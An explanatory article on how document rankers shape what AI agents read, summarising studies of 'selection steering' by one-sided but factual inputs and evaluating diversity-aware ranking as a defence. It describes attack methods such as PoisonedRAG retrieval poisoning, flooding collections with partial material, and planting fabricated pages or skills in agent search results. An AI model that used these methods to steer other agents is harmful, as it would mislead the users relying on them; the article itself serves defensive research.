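# Can diversity-aware ranking protect AI agents from one-sided inputs?

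## How a ranker decides what an AI agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that reads material, makes decisions and acts for a user through software tools. A company might ask one to compare suppliers or recommend a policy on working from home. The agent almost never reads everything written on the subject. Software called a ranker scores the available documents and passes a handful to the agent, which works from those. Whoever controls the ranker, or knows how to get documents selected, therefore has some influence over the decision, even if they write nothing false.

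Researchers in search and recommendation have long worked on making ranked lists more varied, and more recently on making them fairer to the people whose work appears in them. They mostly had human readers in mind, so whether their methods also protect an AI agent from a slanted selection is a newer question. The answer depends a lot on how the items are selected.

### From the query to the decision

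*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) treats search engines and recommender systems as one kind of system, which holds a repository of items and presents the ones most likely to meet a user's need for information. For language models, the most common version is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents for a question and places them in the model's prompt before it answers.

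Some of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual preparation in an engineering post. Software splits the collection into chunks of at most a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors.

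When a query arrives, the system in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a vector of 1,024 numbers and measures how closely each document's vector points in the same direction. That closeness is the relevance score, the system's estimate of how well a document matches the query. The system retrieves the 50 best matches from a collection of about 52,000 documents and treats the top 20 as its candidate pool, from which it chooses five to give the model. The model therefore answers from roughly one in ten thousand of the documents in the collection.

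Before the final five are chosen from the pool, a system can re-rank the candidates, which means reordering or reselecting them by a second rule. Commercial systems do this routinely. Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search* describes a first pass that ranks documents with a keyword formula or a blend of several rankings, after which a language-understanding model gives the top 50 a new score between 0 and 4. The second model scores only those 50, so a document that came 51st in the first pass is left out, however good it is. Microsoft also sells a version for agents, which can split a complicated request into smaller queries, run them at the same time, re-rank each set of results and merge the best for the model.

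After re-ranking, the system keeps the top *k* documents, where *k* is usually a small number such as 5 or 10, and pastes them into the prompt with the question and instructions. The model then answers or acts.

The simplest ranker sorts documents by relevance, highest first. It scores each document without regard to the others on the list, but the agent bases its decision on the whole list. This is a problem because, as Yang and colleagues point out, every document in the prompt can be highly relevant while all of them argue the same side.

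### Feeds and memories

A recommender feed works in much the same way, except that the system infers what the user needs from past behaviour instead of a typed query. AI agents already have their own feed on Moltbook, a forum site launched in January 2026 where only agents may post. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) used ten weeks of Moltbook records, covering 175,000 agents, to test how well nine recommendation methods predicted which forum an agent would join next. Simple rules based on popularity, or on which forums tend to share members, beat methods that try to learn each agent's tastes. This suggests that a feed tuned for agents may reflect the crowd more than the individual reader. However, the records show only where agents posted, not what the site showed them, so they cannot be used to determine what the agents read.

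Ranking also applies, less obviously, to an agent's own memory. A long-running agent stores far more notes on past conversations and tasks than fit in a prompt, so it has to look them up. *The Retriever Should Remember* (Feng, Ding and Fan, 2026) tests a system in which a similarity search returns 200 candidate memories, a small language model scores some or all of them for relevance, and the top 10 or 20 go into the prompt. Two surveys, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) and *From Storage to Experience* (2026), describe a widely copied formula used in other systems, which combines a memory's relevance, recency and importance.

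Retrieval from an agent's memory follows the same steps and makes the agent dependent on the ranker in the same way. Feng and colleagues observe that a stored experience can affect the agent only if the system retrieves it at the right time. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* adds that the simplest designs put the chosen entries straight into the prompt, which leaves the agent no control over what goes in or when. An agent whose memory system kept retrieving one supplier's late deliveries, and never the punctual ones, would have a one-sided view of its own history with that supplier.

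### How an agent differs from a person scrolling

People read a results page from the top down with fading attention, and most older ranking theory assumes this. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, argue that the assumption fails for language models, which take in all the retrieved documents as a whole. Position still matters, though. When the researchers moved one useful passage through a set of useless ones, a small model, Qwen 7B, was most accurate with the passage near the beginning or the end and least accurate with it in the middle.

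The same researchers found that models are worse than people at ignoring bad results. They gave six models one useful passage and four that did not contain the answer. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when those four were on topic and misleading than when they were only weakly distracting. This matters for any attempt to correct a slanted selection, because most remedies add documents that a ranking based on relevance alone would have left out.

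A person who distrusts the first five results can also scroll to the sixth, while an agent sees nothing below the cutoff unless it searches again. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to an open search service in the second half of 2025. About half of the sessions consisted of a single query. The software almost always asked for 1, 5 or 10 documents, and only 1.35% of sessions changed that number. When agents did send further queries, nearly a third were close repeats of the previous one, and the two sets of results overlapped by about 78%. Queries that tried a new angle were slightly more common, and their results overlapped by only about 7%. A second search can therefore bring in new material, provided the agent asks a sufficiently different question.

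An agent's accuracy depends heavily on what its searches return. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and two co-authors, 2026) followed six agents through 830 hard research questions. Each search returned five results, with a snippet of text from each. The agents typically ran 14 to 33 searches per question but opened only one to three full pages, and the snippets made up 66 to 85% of their prompts. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others did not. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

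Extra searching fixed few of the failures. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a piece of research, found a similar pattern. About half of the right papers never appeared in any of an agent's search results, and the first search returned about two-thirds of those that did.

These tests measure fact-finding, and the problem may well be worse for disputed questions. An agent that lacks a fact can tell that it is missing and has a reason to keep looking, but an agent that reads five documents that agree with each other has no such sign that another view is missing.

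### One-sided input

A one-sided input is a set of individually ordinary documents that together favour one conclusion more than a stated reference mix does. The reference has to be stated because no mix is neutral by default. It could be the mix in the candidate pool, the mix in published research, or an even split between the sides, and whether the same documents count as one-sided can depend on which is used. Selection steering occurs when the choice of documents changes what the agent decides while the question and instructions stay fixed.

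Selection steering differs from better-known attacks such as prompt injection, in which a document carries instructions, such as a hidden instruction to recommend a certain product. Developers can at least try to train a model to treat retrieved text as data and never as orders. Selection steering uses no orders, so a content filter has no single malicious string to remove, as Usman (2026) notes in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*.

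False documents are a separate problem from one-sided ones. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which five malicious texts per question, planted among millions of documents, produced the attacker's chosen answer 90 to 97% of the time. Fact-checking is a sensible defence against that attack, but it doesn't help when every claim is true. In their own experiments, Yang and colleagues added 588 one-sided documents to a collection, and two people checked 252 of them. After review, they judged that each of those made verifiable claims, backed by its sources, and clearly took one side. The usual measures of answer quality don't detect one-sidedness either. Faithfulness, for example, measures whether an answer agrees with the documents in the prompt, so an accurate summary of five one-sided documents passes.

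Someone can make an agent's inputs one-sided on purpose, by flooding the collection with true but partial material or adjusting the ranker. It can also happen unintentionally, when one side of a debate publishes more or uses the same words as the query.

Evidence can also be lopsided because the facts are. If nine in ten sound studies find that a treatment works, a selection that leans nine to one is a fair sample, and an even split would mislead. An agent should be swayed by such evidence. As Usman puts it, "Updating on relevant evidence is intended behavior." The agent, or the developer who trusted the ranker, goes wrong by treating an unrepresentative selection as representative. Making the agent ignore its documents is not a defence either, because it would then be very hard to steer and of no use to anyone.

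### Ten documents on a workplace policy

A small invented example lets us compare remedies on equal terms. Its topic comes from Usman's experiments, in which agents read posts about office and remote work and then chose between a full return to the office, a hybrid arrangement and a remote-first policy. Suppose a company asks its agent whether to require a full return to the office. The candidate pool holds ten documents, and the agent will read five.

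| Document | Stance on the policy | Relevance | In the top five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | supports | .95 | yes |
| d2 | supports | .94 | yes |
| d3 | supports | .93 | yes |
| d4 | supports | .92 | yes |
| d5 | supports | .91 | yes |
| d6 | opposes | .88 | no |
| d7 | neutral | .86 | no |
| d8 | opposes | .84 | no |
| d9 | opposes | .70 | no |
| d10 | neutral | .60 | no |

Documents d1 and d2 are near-duplicates, with a similarity of .95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Every other pair has a similarity of .50.

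Sorting by relevance and keeping the top *k* = 5 documents gives the agent d1 to d5, with a mean relevance of .93. All five support the policy, while the pool was 50% supporting, 30% opposing and 20% neutral, so the input is badly one-sided relative to the pool. The best opposing document, d6, missed the cut by only .03.

Two standard scores measure the quality of such a selection. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the selection includes. nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevance of the listed documents, giving less weight to those further down the list, and divides the total by the highest possible total. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) explains that a perfect ranking therefore scores 1.

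Neither recall nor nDCG measures stance. Human judges could reasonably mark all ten documents as equally relevant, since all ten are about the policy. Any five of them would then have a recall of one half and an nDCG of 1, whether or not they take the same side. nDCG also gives less weight to documents lower in the ranking, on the assumption that readers tire as they move down the page. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) argues that this discount fits poorly when a model takes in the passages as a set, so a fall in nDCG is only a rough guide to what an agent loses.

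Four remedies from search and recommendation could change which five documents the agent reads. Content diversity favours documents that differ from one another in wording or meaning, whichever side they take. A stance quota reserves a fixed number of places for supporting, opposing and neutral documents. Calibration makes the mix of categories in the list match a chosen target. Exposure fairness gives documents or sources of similar merit similar amounts of the reader's attention, usually over many rankings.

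For each remedy, the two main questions are how much less the agent's decision moves when someone slants the selection, and how much relevance or answer quality we lose by using it. Evidence that a method treats publishers more fairly or produces better answers does not settle the first question, because a ranker can divide attention quite evenly among publishers who all hold the same opinion.

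## How far one-sided selection changes an agent's decisions

To judge whether a ranker protects an agent, we first need to measure how much one-sided selection changes the agent's decisions. Usman does this with a counterfactual evidence audit, which gives the same agent the same question after two mirrored selections, one slanted each way, and measures how far apart its decisions are. Testing the agent with only one slanted list is not enough, because an agent that would have chosen remote work anyway looks steered by any list that favours remote work.

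### Measuring steering with mirrored selections

Each decision in Usman's study has three options. The office-centred option scores 0, a hybrid arrangement scores 1 and the remote-centred option scores 2. The agent decides once after an office-leaning selection and once after a remote-leaning one, and Usman repeats this pair of runs *n* times with different draws of posts. The steering measure is the average difference:

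Δ = (1/n) × Σ [Y(office selection, s) − Y(remote selection, s)], summed over the pairs s = 1 to n

Y is the score of the agent's decision. A negative Δ means the decisions followed the selection, since office-leaning posts pulled the score down towards 0. A Δ of zero means the average decision was the same after both selections. The lowest possible value is −2, which occurs when an agent chooses the office after every office-leaning selection and remote work after every remote-leaning one.

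For example, after 50 office-leaning selections, Llama 3.2-3B (a small model from Meta that anyone can download and run) chose the hybrid policy 34 times and remote-first 16 times, for a mean score of (34 × 1 + 16 × 2) / 50 = 1.32. After 50 remote-leaning selections, it chose remote-first every time, for a mean of 2.00. Δ is therefore 1.32 − 2.00 = −0.68.

The office-leaning posts account for all of that shift, because Llama also chose remote-first 50 times out of 50 after a balanced selection. The remote-leaning posts could not raise the score any further. None of the 50 office-leaning selections got Llama to choose a full return to the office. Δ measures only how much control the selection has, not which policy is correct.

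The simplest way to see what a change of ranker does to an agent is to run the agent under both rankers. Estimating steering from logs of earlier searches would avoid those runs, but Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search Shapes Conclusions* why a correction for biased search can't do this. Their method uses the documents an agent opened to estimate the average evidence in the whole candidate pool. A good estimate of that average doesn't depend on how the agent searched, so the difference between the estimates from two searches is zero on average, even when the searches showed the agent very different evidence.

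### One pool of posts, two curators

Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, wrote Usman's 100 posts about remote and office work. There are twenty posts at each of five stance levels, from strongly on one side through neutral to strongly on the other. Within each level, five posts are calm, five measured, five heated and five inflammatory. A curator can therefore pick a slanted set that is no angrier or more extreme than a matching set for the other side. Gemma wrote in one office-leaning post that "spontaneous, in-person problem-solving thrives best when people are near each other", and in a remote-leaning one that "Trusting employees to manage their environment is key."

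The posts are opinions with almost no facts, so an agent has little to check. The two sides were balanced using labels from the model that wrote the posts, and no human judges confirmed that they are equally persuasive.

Across the whole study, agents made six decisions a company might face:

- where staff should work
- whether to expand or shrink the offices
- how far from an office to hire
- how much attendance should count in performance reviews
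- who may have an exception to the rules
- whether teams should sit together

In the first experiment, agents decided only where staff should work. Each agent read 50 posts in batches of five, as if scrolling through a feed, and chose to like, share or skip each one before deciding. The office-leaning feed held 40 office posts and 10 neutral ones, and the remote-leaning feed held 40 remote posts and 10 neutral ones. Llama moved by −0.68 in this experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.80 to −0.54.

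In a second version, every feed contained the same 50 posts in a different order, with either the office posts or the remote posts last. The difference shrank to −0.06, which is too small to tell apart from zero. Llama's decision depended on which posts it read, but there was no clear sign that their order mattered.

Gemma 4, the other model in this experiment, chose the hybrid policy in all 300 runs, and in all 50 runs where it saw no posts. It may really be resistant to the pressure, or it may favor the middle option so strongly that a question with three answers can't detect any effect.

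Counting an agent's choices can hide large differences in how strongly an input sways it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked language models to recommend one of two closely matched products, one of which carried a line of sales talk such as a best-seller claim. They then raised that product's price until the models picked it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sales lines each won at least 95% of the choices, but the price premium needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Similarly, an agent that always gives the same answer could be close to changing it or far from it, and Δ would be zero in both cases.

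### Predicting the response from five documents

Running an agent through 50 posts for every decision it might make is slow, so Usman tested whether five would be enough. Usman used seven families of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), developing the method on four and fixing the procedure before testing it on the other three, LFM2.5, Granite 4 and Apertus. Each of these three made all six decisions, which gives 18 combinations of model and decision, with 20 pairs of runs for each.

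In the short version, the agent read five posts that all leaned one way. In the long version, it read 45 posts, 35 leaning that way and 10 neutral. The two versions shared no posts, so the short one could not succeed just by containing the long one's most persuasive posts.

The 18 combinations ranked in nearly the same order by five-post effect as by 45-post effect, with a rank correlation of .855, where 1 would mean an identical order. Usman also used the five-post effect as a forecast of the 45-post effect. It was off by .167 on average, compared with .436 for a forecast of no steering. A third forecast, which gave each decision the average effect seen in the four development models, was off by .369. That larger error rules out the explanation that some questions are simply easier to sway for every model.

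Thirteen of the 18 combinations moved by at least .20 in the long version, and the short version matched the direction in 12 of those 13. With the same .20 threshold, the short version detected nine of the 13 and produced no false positives. Three of the four it missed were in Apertus. A developer can therefore take a positive result from the short version seriously, but a negative result does not show that the agent is safe.

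One miss was on performance reviews, where posts in favour of the office made Apertus less inclined to count attendance, a shift of .35 in the wrong direction. The short test had shown almost no shift (.05).

The differences between questions within a single model are as striking as those between models. Granite 4 moved a full step on the workplace policy (−1.00) but barely moved on who may have exceptions (−0.05). LFM2.5 shifted little on most questions but moved by −0.60 on performance reviews. An agent's shift on one decision is therefore a poor guide to its shift on another, even when both draw on the same posts.

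### From a feed to retrieved documents

Most agents don't scroll through a feed and like posts. Usman therefore gave the same seven models the same 45 posts as a single dossier of retrieved documents, as in RAG. The posts were in the same order, but the models didn't react to them along the way. The table shows each model's average over the six decisions.

| Model | Steering, 5 posts | Steering, 45-post feed | Steering, 45-document RAG | Steering removed by a warning | Shift caused by a balanced dossier |
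|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | −.058 | −.133 | −.108 | −.008 | .358 |
| GLM-4.7 | −.117 | −.092 | −.333 | .017 | .117 |
| Apertus | −.283 | −.358 | −.558 | .042 | .283 |
| GPT-OSS | −.683 | −.667 | −.533 | .008 | .133 |
| Granite 4 | −.567 | −.617 | −.817 | −.042 | .242 |
| Nemotron 3 | −.567 | −.650 | −.825 | −.017 | .117 |
| OLMo 3 | −.683 | −.825 | −1.017 | .175 | .483 |

Models that moved more in the feed also tended to move more in RAG, with a rank correlation of .750 (p = .033). Five of the seven moved further in RAG than in the feed, which counts against the idea that the social setting causes the shift. GLM-4.7 barely moved in the feed but clearly moved in RAG. The five-post test, which used the feed format, predicted the RAG results less well, with a correlation of .631 that was not statistically significant (p = .071). Usman advises developers to build a short test in the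 format that the agent will use.

The fifth column shows the effect of a simple defence, a note at the top of the dossier warning the model that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one viewpoint. The note ended, "Treat prevalence as unrepresentative and assess each claim on its merits." Steering fell by .025 on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect (p = .281), and it rose slightly in three models. OLMo 3 accounts for the entire average decrease, because the changes in the other six models cancel out.

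One likely reason is that the note indicates that something is missing without supplying it. The model can give less weight to the 35 posts on one side, but it still has nothing from the other side to compare them with.

An agent that can search might do better if the prompt tells it to look for evidence against its leading idea. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this on agents that had first received a wrong suggestion from the user. The suggestion cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points. With the instruction added, its accuracy was 40 points higher than with the suggestion alone. The same instruction made MiniMax M2.5 open more of the contrary documents but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. Such instructions can work, but each one needs testing on the model that will receive it.

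The models' choices also shifted after they read a balanced dossier, which is a caution for the remedies ahead. The last column of the table compares their choices after reading 20 office posts, 20 remote posts and five neutral ones with their choices after reading nothing. The average shift ranged from .117 to .483 of a step. Some of that is probably noise, because the measure averages the size of each shift regardless of direction, so random variation alone would push it above zero. But LFM2.5, the hardest of the seven models to steer with slanted documents, shifted more after the balanced dossier than any other model except OLMo 3.

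Perhaps an even split of opinion leads a model to compromise when it would otherwise have picked a side. Whatever the cause, a perfectly balanced ranking still influences the agent, and someone has to decide whether they want that influence.

### Three frontier agents that barely moved

The seven open-weight models are fairly small. Usman also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on each of the GPT-5.6 models Sol, Terra and Luna. After 45 slanted documents, most effects were between 0 and −.20. The largest was −.40, for both Sol and Luna on performance reviews. None of the 18 effects remained statistically significant after Usman corrected for running 18 tests.

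The test was too small to prove that frontier agents resist steering. Each effect was estimated from only 20 pairs of runs, so an agent could be steered in two out of five decisions and still produce a null result. Suppose the agent's decision moved one step in the direction of the slant in eight of the 20 pairs, and the other 12 pairs showed no difference, for a Δ of −.40. Chance alone would produce eight shifts all in one direction less than 1% of the time, but correcting for 18 tests raises the p-value to about .14, which counts as null.

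The short test is more worrying. Five slanted documents moved Luna by between −.65 and −.75 on all six decisions, and moved Sol by up to −.70. These effects are several times larger than most effects after 45 documents. The short set had no neutral documents, which may explain part of the gap. But agents usually get only a handful of documents, so the short test is more realistic than the 45-document test, in which Codex looked robust.

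It is also unclear how much of the resistance came from the models themselves. Codex runs its models with OpenAI's own instructions and software, and Usman tested it with tools switched off and reasoning effort set to low. The same model might behave differently inside another company's agent. Still, sustained one-sided reading moved these agents much less than it moved most of the smaller models, which is evidence against the claim that all agents are easy to steer.

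### Human arguments on a hundred issues

All of this comes from one topic and one set of machine-written posts. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, cover far more ground with better material. They took 107 disputed questions from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, from gun control to whether golf is a sport, along with about a thousand arguments written by people for one side or the other. They rewrote each question in neutral terms and asked models to pick a side under four conditions:

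- no arguments
- arguments for one side only
- three arguments against one
- equal numbers for each side

Five models answered all 107 questions, with 15 trials of each of six phrasings. Each of these models received 105,930 prompts. Four more models, from OpenAI and xAI, answered only the ten questions on which the first five disagreed most.

The researchers gave each model an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. For each set of arguments, they counted the change in how often the model gave its most common answer, but only if that answer differed from the one it gave without arguments. Scores ranged from 5.19 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.14 for Claude Opus 4 on the full set of questions, and from 5.67 for Grok 3 mini to 10.58 for Grok 3 on the ten most disputed.

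These numbers look low for a paper that concludes an authoritative source can easily sway a model. Part of the reason is that the score counts only flips, and the models' answers were often consistent from the start. In 39% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time before reading anything. The score also gives flips after balanced arguments three times the weight of flips after one-sided ones. It is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure steering.

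The effect is clearer on individual questions, such as whether to take down historic statues. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to that question split evenly when it had no arguments to read. It supported removal every time when it read only arguments in favour, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when it read only arguments against. Support for removal therefore differed by about 97 percentage points between the two selections. When each list included one dissenting argument, for a three-to-one mix, the model supported removal 93.3% of the time with the majority in favour and opposed it 59.4% of the time with the majority against. The gap was then about 53 points, a fall of nearly half.

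A single dissenting argument can have an even larger effect. Llama 3.1 405B turned against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in 100% of trials when it read only arguments against it, but in 6.7% when it also read one argument in favour. A single dissenting argument moved eight of the nine models by more than 50 points on at least one question. This is promising for any method that adds a missing view to the list, but it also means that someone who controls one place in a list can have a great deal of influence.

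Answers to other questions barely changed. Every model that answered the full set had some issues on which purely one-sided arguments did not shift its answer, and a few shifts went in the opposite direction to the arguments. For example, arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2 points more likely to favour a ban.

Triedman and Shmatikov also found a second case in which balanced material changed a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of trials when the prompt contained no arguments, but it no longer declined when the prompt contained arguments, even in equal numbers on each side. Developers who rely on a model's reluctance to take sides can't assume that it will stay reluctant once retrieval adds arguments to the prompt.

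Models from the same family tended to respond to the same arguments (median correlation .722), more so than models from different families (.511). When many agents read the same ranking, a selection that steers one will therefore often steer others like it.

### Agents that search, choose tools and buy

MILLSTONE measured models' stated opinions, which may not match what an agent does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both opinions and actions. Models read up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures. Before and after the reading, each model answered survey questions on political topics and carried out tasks in which its choice of software tool implied a position.

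| Model | Stated positions that changed | Tool choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% |

The stated positions consistently moved towards the politics of the texts. Gemini's actions changed about twice as often as its stated views, so a test that only measures opinions could miss much of the effect. The gap was wider for GPT-5 when it did its own research online instead of reading the supplied texts, with only 1.7% of its stated positions changing but 9.9% of its tool choices.

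Geng and colleagues then blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey topic to test how much the effect depended on them. This made hardly any difference when Grok 4 read conservative texts. In a smaller set of cases, 90.0% of its positions shifted with no sentences blanked out, 86.7% with the ten most relevant blanked out, and 90.0% with 200 blanked out. The influence seems to come from the general outlook of the text as much as from what it says about the topic. Sorting documents by their stance on one question may therefore miss some of this influence, since a document may count as neutral on that question and still shift the agent's position in one direction.

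The order of documents can also matter more when agents search for themselves than it did in Usman's experiment. Xiao and Yu built small fictional worlds in which some documents supported the right answer to a question and others supported a wrong one. The first page of search results always held one of each, plus a neutral document, and the researchers swapped the order of the two opposing documents. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made Claude Opus 5 adopt that answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models tested; the tenth, Claude Fable 5, left too many answers blank to tell. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, nine of the ten showed no effect of order, much as in Usman's experiment.

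Opus 5's behaviour suggests why. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, the model opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 runs and never chose the wrong answer in those runs. In the other 142, it didn't open that document and was wrong 43% of the time. Order may not matter to an agent that reads everything it is given, but it affects what an agent reads when, as in this test, the agent chooses what to open and has only three searches or page views.

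Xiao and colleagues found the same mechanism with real studies. Two open-weight models researched 200 medical questions, with the same pool of studies ranked either supporting-first or opposing-first. The average direction of the studies they opened differed by .24 between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers did not measure the agents' decisions, so this result shows only a shift in what the agents read.

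A direct test would be most useful for purchases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a mock shop for agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents saw eight products in two rows of four and put one in the cart. The researchers shuffled the positions over 500 scenarios for each type of product. By their estimates, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any other given product by about 3.4 for Claude, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference, which fits the poor record of warnings elsewhere.

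But Allouah and colleagues changed the products' positions and the shop's labels while showing the agent the same eight products every time. There appears to be no published test that gives a current frontier agent two mirrored selections of ordinary products or reviews and records what it buys. For now, the effect of selection on purchases can only be guessed from its effect on stated choices and from the effect of position on purchases.

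Researchers have often tested newer agents with false material, and the results vary widely by model. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted fabricated pages in the search results of 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product or service, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2% by placing one false article at the top of the results. Both tests used false pages, so these figures don't measure how far one-sided selection alone changes an agent's decisions.

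One result from Chen and colleagues does apply here. In a side experiment, they asked agents about add-on skills for AI software, where a recommendation amounts to a command to install something. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had looked perfect in the main test, made the opposite error and rejected OpenClaw, which is genuine agent software, in 8 of 10 cases where the researchers had planted nothing. An agent can therefore be hard to fool either because it weighs evidence well or because it rejects good evidence along with bad.

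### What a protective ranker has to do

A protective ranker's first job is to shrink Δ, the contrast between mirrored curators. We can test this by measuring Δ with an ordinary ranker and again with the protective one. For example, a protective ranker that moved Llama's Δ from −0.68 to −0.17 would remove three-quarters of the steering.

A ranker could pass that test by returning the same five documents every time, or none. Δ would be zero, but the agent couldn't learn anything. A second test therefore has to change the evidence itself, not just the selection from it. Suppose most of the sound studies in one pool find that a full return to the office drives good staff away, and most in another pool find that it doesn't. The agent's decision *should* differ between the two pools. A protective ranker has to preserve that difference while shrinking Δ.

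In the ten-document example, a curator who wants staff back in the office sends d1 to d5. A curator who opposes this can send d6, d8 and d9, but has to fill the last two places with the neutral documents, d7 and d10. The two lists share no documents. A ranker that receives only one list can reorder it but cannot restore what the curator left out, so it needs access to all ten documents.

A trial can show whether a ranker helps if it uses an agent that responds to selection, such as Llama 3.2-3B. On Gemma 4, any ranker would appear to work, because Δ was already zero before any intervention.

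## Content diversity: removing repetition, and what it costs in relevance

A list can be one-sided because it repeats the same argument in slightly different words. Content diversity addresses this by favouring documents that differ from one another. The best-known method is built into LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems. Developers can turn it on with a single setting, but *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the toolkits offer no guidance on when to do so.

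### Maximal marginal relevance

Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced the method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), in 1998. MMR picks documents one at a time. At each step it scores every remaining document d and picks the one with the highest score:

MMR(d) = λ × relevance(d) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between d and any document already picked)

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the balance between relevance and novelty. At λ = 1 the penalty disappears, and MMR sorts by relevance alone.

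With equal weights (λ = .5), the ranker first picks d1, the most relevant of the ten documents on office work. Its near-duplicate d2 has relevance .94 but similarity .95 to d1, so it scores .5 × .94 − .5 × .95 = −.005. Document d3 scores .5 × .93 − .5 × .50 = .215 and is picked second. Every document except d2 has the same similarity to those already picked, so d4, d5 and d6 follow in order of relevance. The agent reads d1, d3, d4, d5 and d6, and the mean relevance falls from .93 to .918.

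MMR removed the duplicate with very little loss of relevance. But four of the five selected documents still support the policy, compared with half of the pool. MMR picked the one opposing document, d6, only because it was next in order of relevance, and would have picked it even if it had been a sixth supporting document.

A stronger preference for diversity wouldn't help. Any λ above 0 and below about .88 produces the same five documents, because d1 and d2 are the only pair that MMR distinguishes from the rest. MMR would also treat a one-sided list as varied if its documents differed in wording and argument. One might defend office work because it helps new staff learn, another because it protects confidential data, and a third because the lease is already paid.

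MMR can also make the opposite error. A document arguing that office attendance raises output and one arguing that it doesn't may share most of their vocabulary, and MMR could then drop the second as a repeat.

### Counting distinct documents

While MMR compares a candidate with one earlier pick at a time, a determinantal point process (DPP) evaluates the whole set at once. It gives each possible set a probability proportional to the determinant of the set's similarity matrix, a grid holding the similarity of every pair of documents. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes this determinant as the square of the volume that the documents span. That volume is very small when the documents point in nearly the same direction.

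For two documents with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². This is .0975 for d1 and d2 and .75 for d1 and d3, so a DPP that ignores relevance is nearly eight times as likely to choose d1 and d3. Systems that use DPPs for ranking can weight each document by its relevance and build the list greedily, one document at a time. On the ten-document example, this selects the same five documents as MMR.

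Friedman and Dieng's own contribution, the Vendi score, measures how varied a list is. It is the effective number of distinct documents on the list. To compute it, divide the similarity matrix by the number of documents *n* and find the eigenvalues e₁ to eₙ of the result, which always add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ eᵢ × ln eᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the documents are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. For two documents, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The near-duplicates d1 and d2 have eigenvalues of .975 and .025 and a score of 1.12, so together they count as little more than one document. Documents d1 and d3 have eigenvalues of .75 and .25 and a score of 1.75.

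The five most relevant documents, d1 to d5, have a Vendi score of 2.94, and MMR's selection raises this to 3.41. The score doesn't measure stance, so five supporting documents with no near-duplicates would also score 3.41, as would d3, d6, d7, d8 and d9, which include all three opposing documents.

### Steering by repetition

Content diversity can counter one form of steering, in which a single party fills the list by repeating itself. Suppose that d2 to d5 were all rewordings of d1, and that any two of these five documents had a similarity of .95. Sorting by relevance would still return d1 to d5, which would amount to only 1.25 distinct documents. MMR with equal weights would keep only one of the five, returning d1, d6, d7, d8 and d9, of which one is supporting, three are opposing and one is neutral. The mean relevance would fall to .846, a much larger drop than before.

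This protection depends on the embedding model giving the copies similar embeddings. A party that deliberately varies its documents can avoid the penalty, a problem discussed in a later section.

Some evidence suggests that repetition sways language models. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents that take a side on them. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models growing sets of up to ten documents, all opposing the answer the model gave without documents. One version used distinct documents, and the other used paraphrases of a single document.

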